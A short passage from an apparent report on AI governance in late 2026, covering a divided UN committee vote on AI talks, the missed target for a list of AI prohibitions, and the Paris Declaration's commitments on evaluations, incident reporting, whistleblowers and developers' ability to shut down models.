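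Countries disagreed even about where to hold discussions. On 25 November a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in talks on non-military AI (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). The United States and the European Union had objected to it.

By early December governments had not agreed on a general list of AI prohibitions or begun negotiating a treaty containing one, so they will almost certainly miss the target. The most concrete commitments came on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It covers common evaluation methods, reporting of serious incidents and whistleblower protection. Developers also promised to have ways to shut down their models,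 including during training, but the declaration does not specify when they would have to do so.
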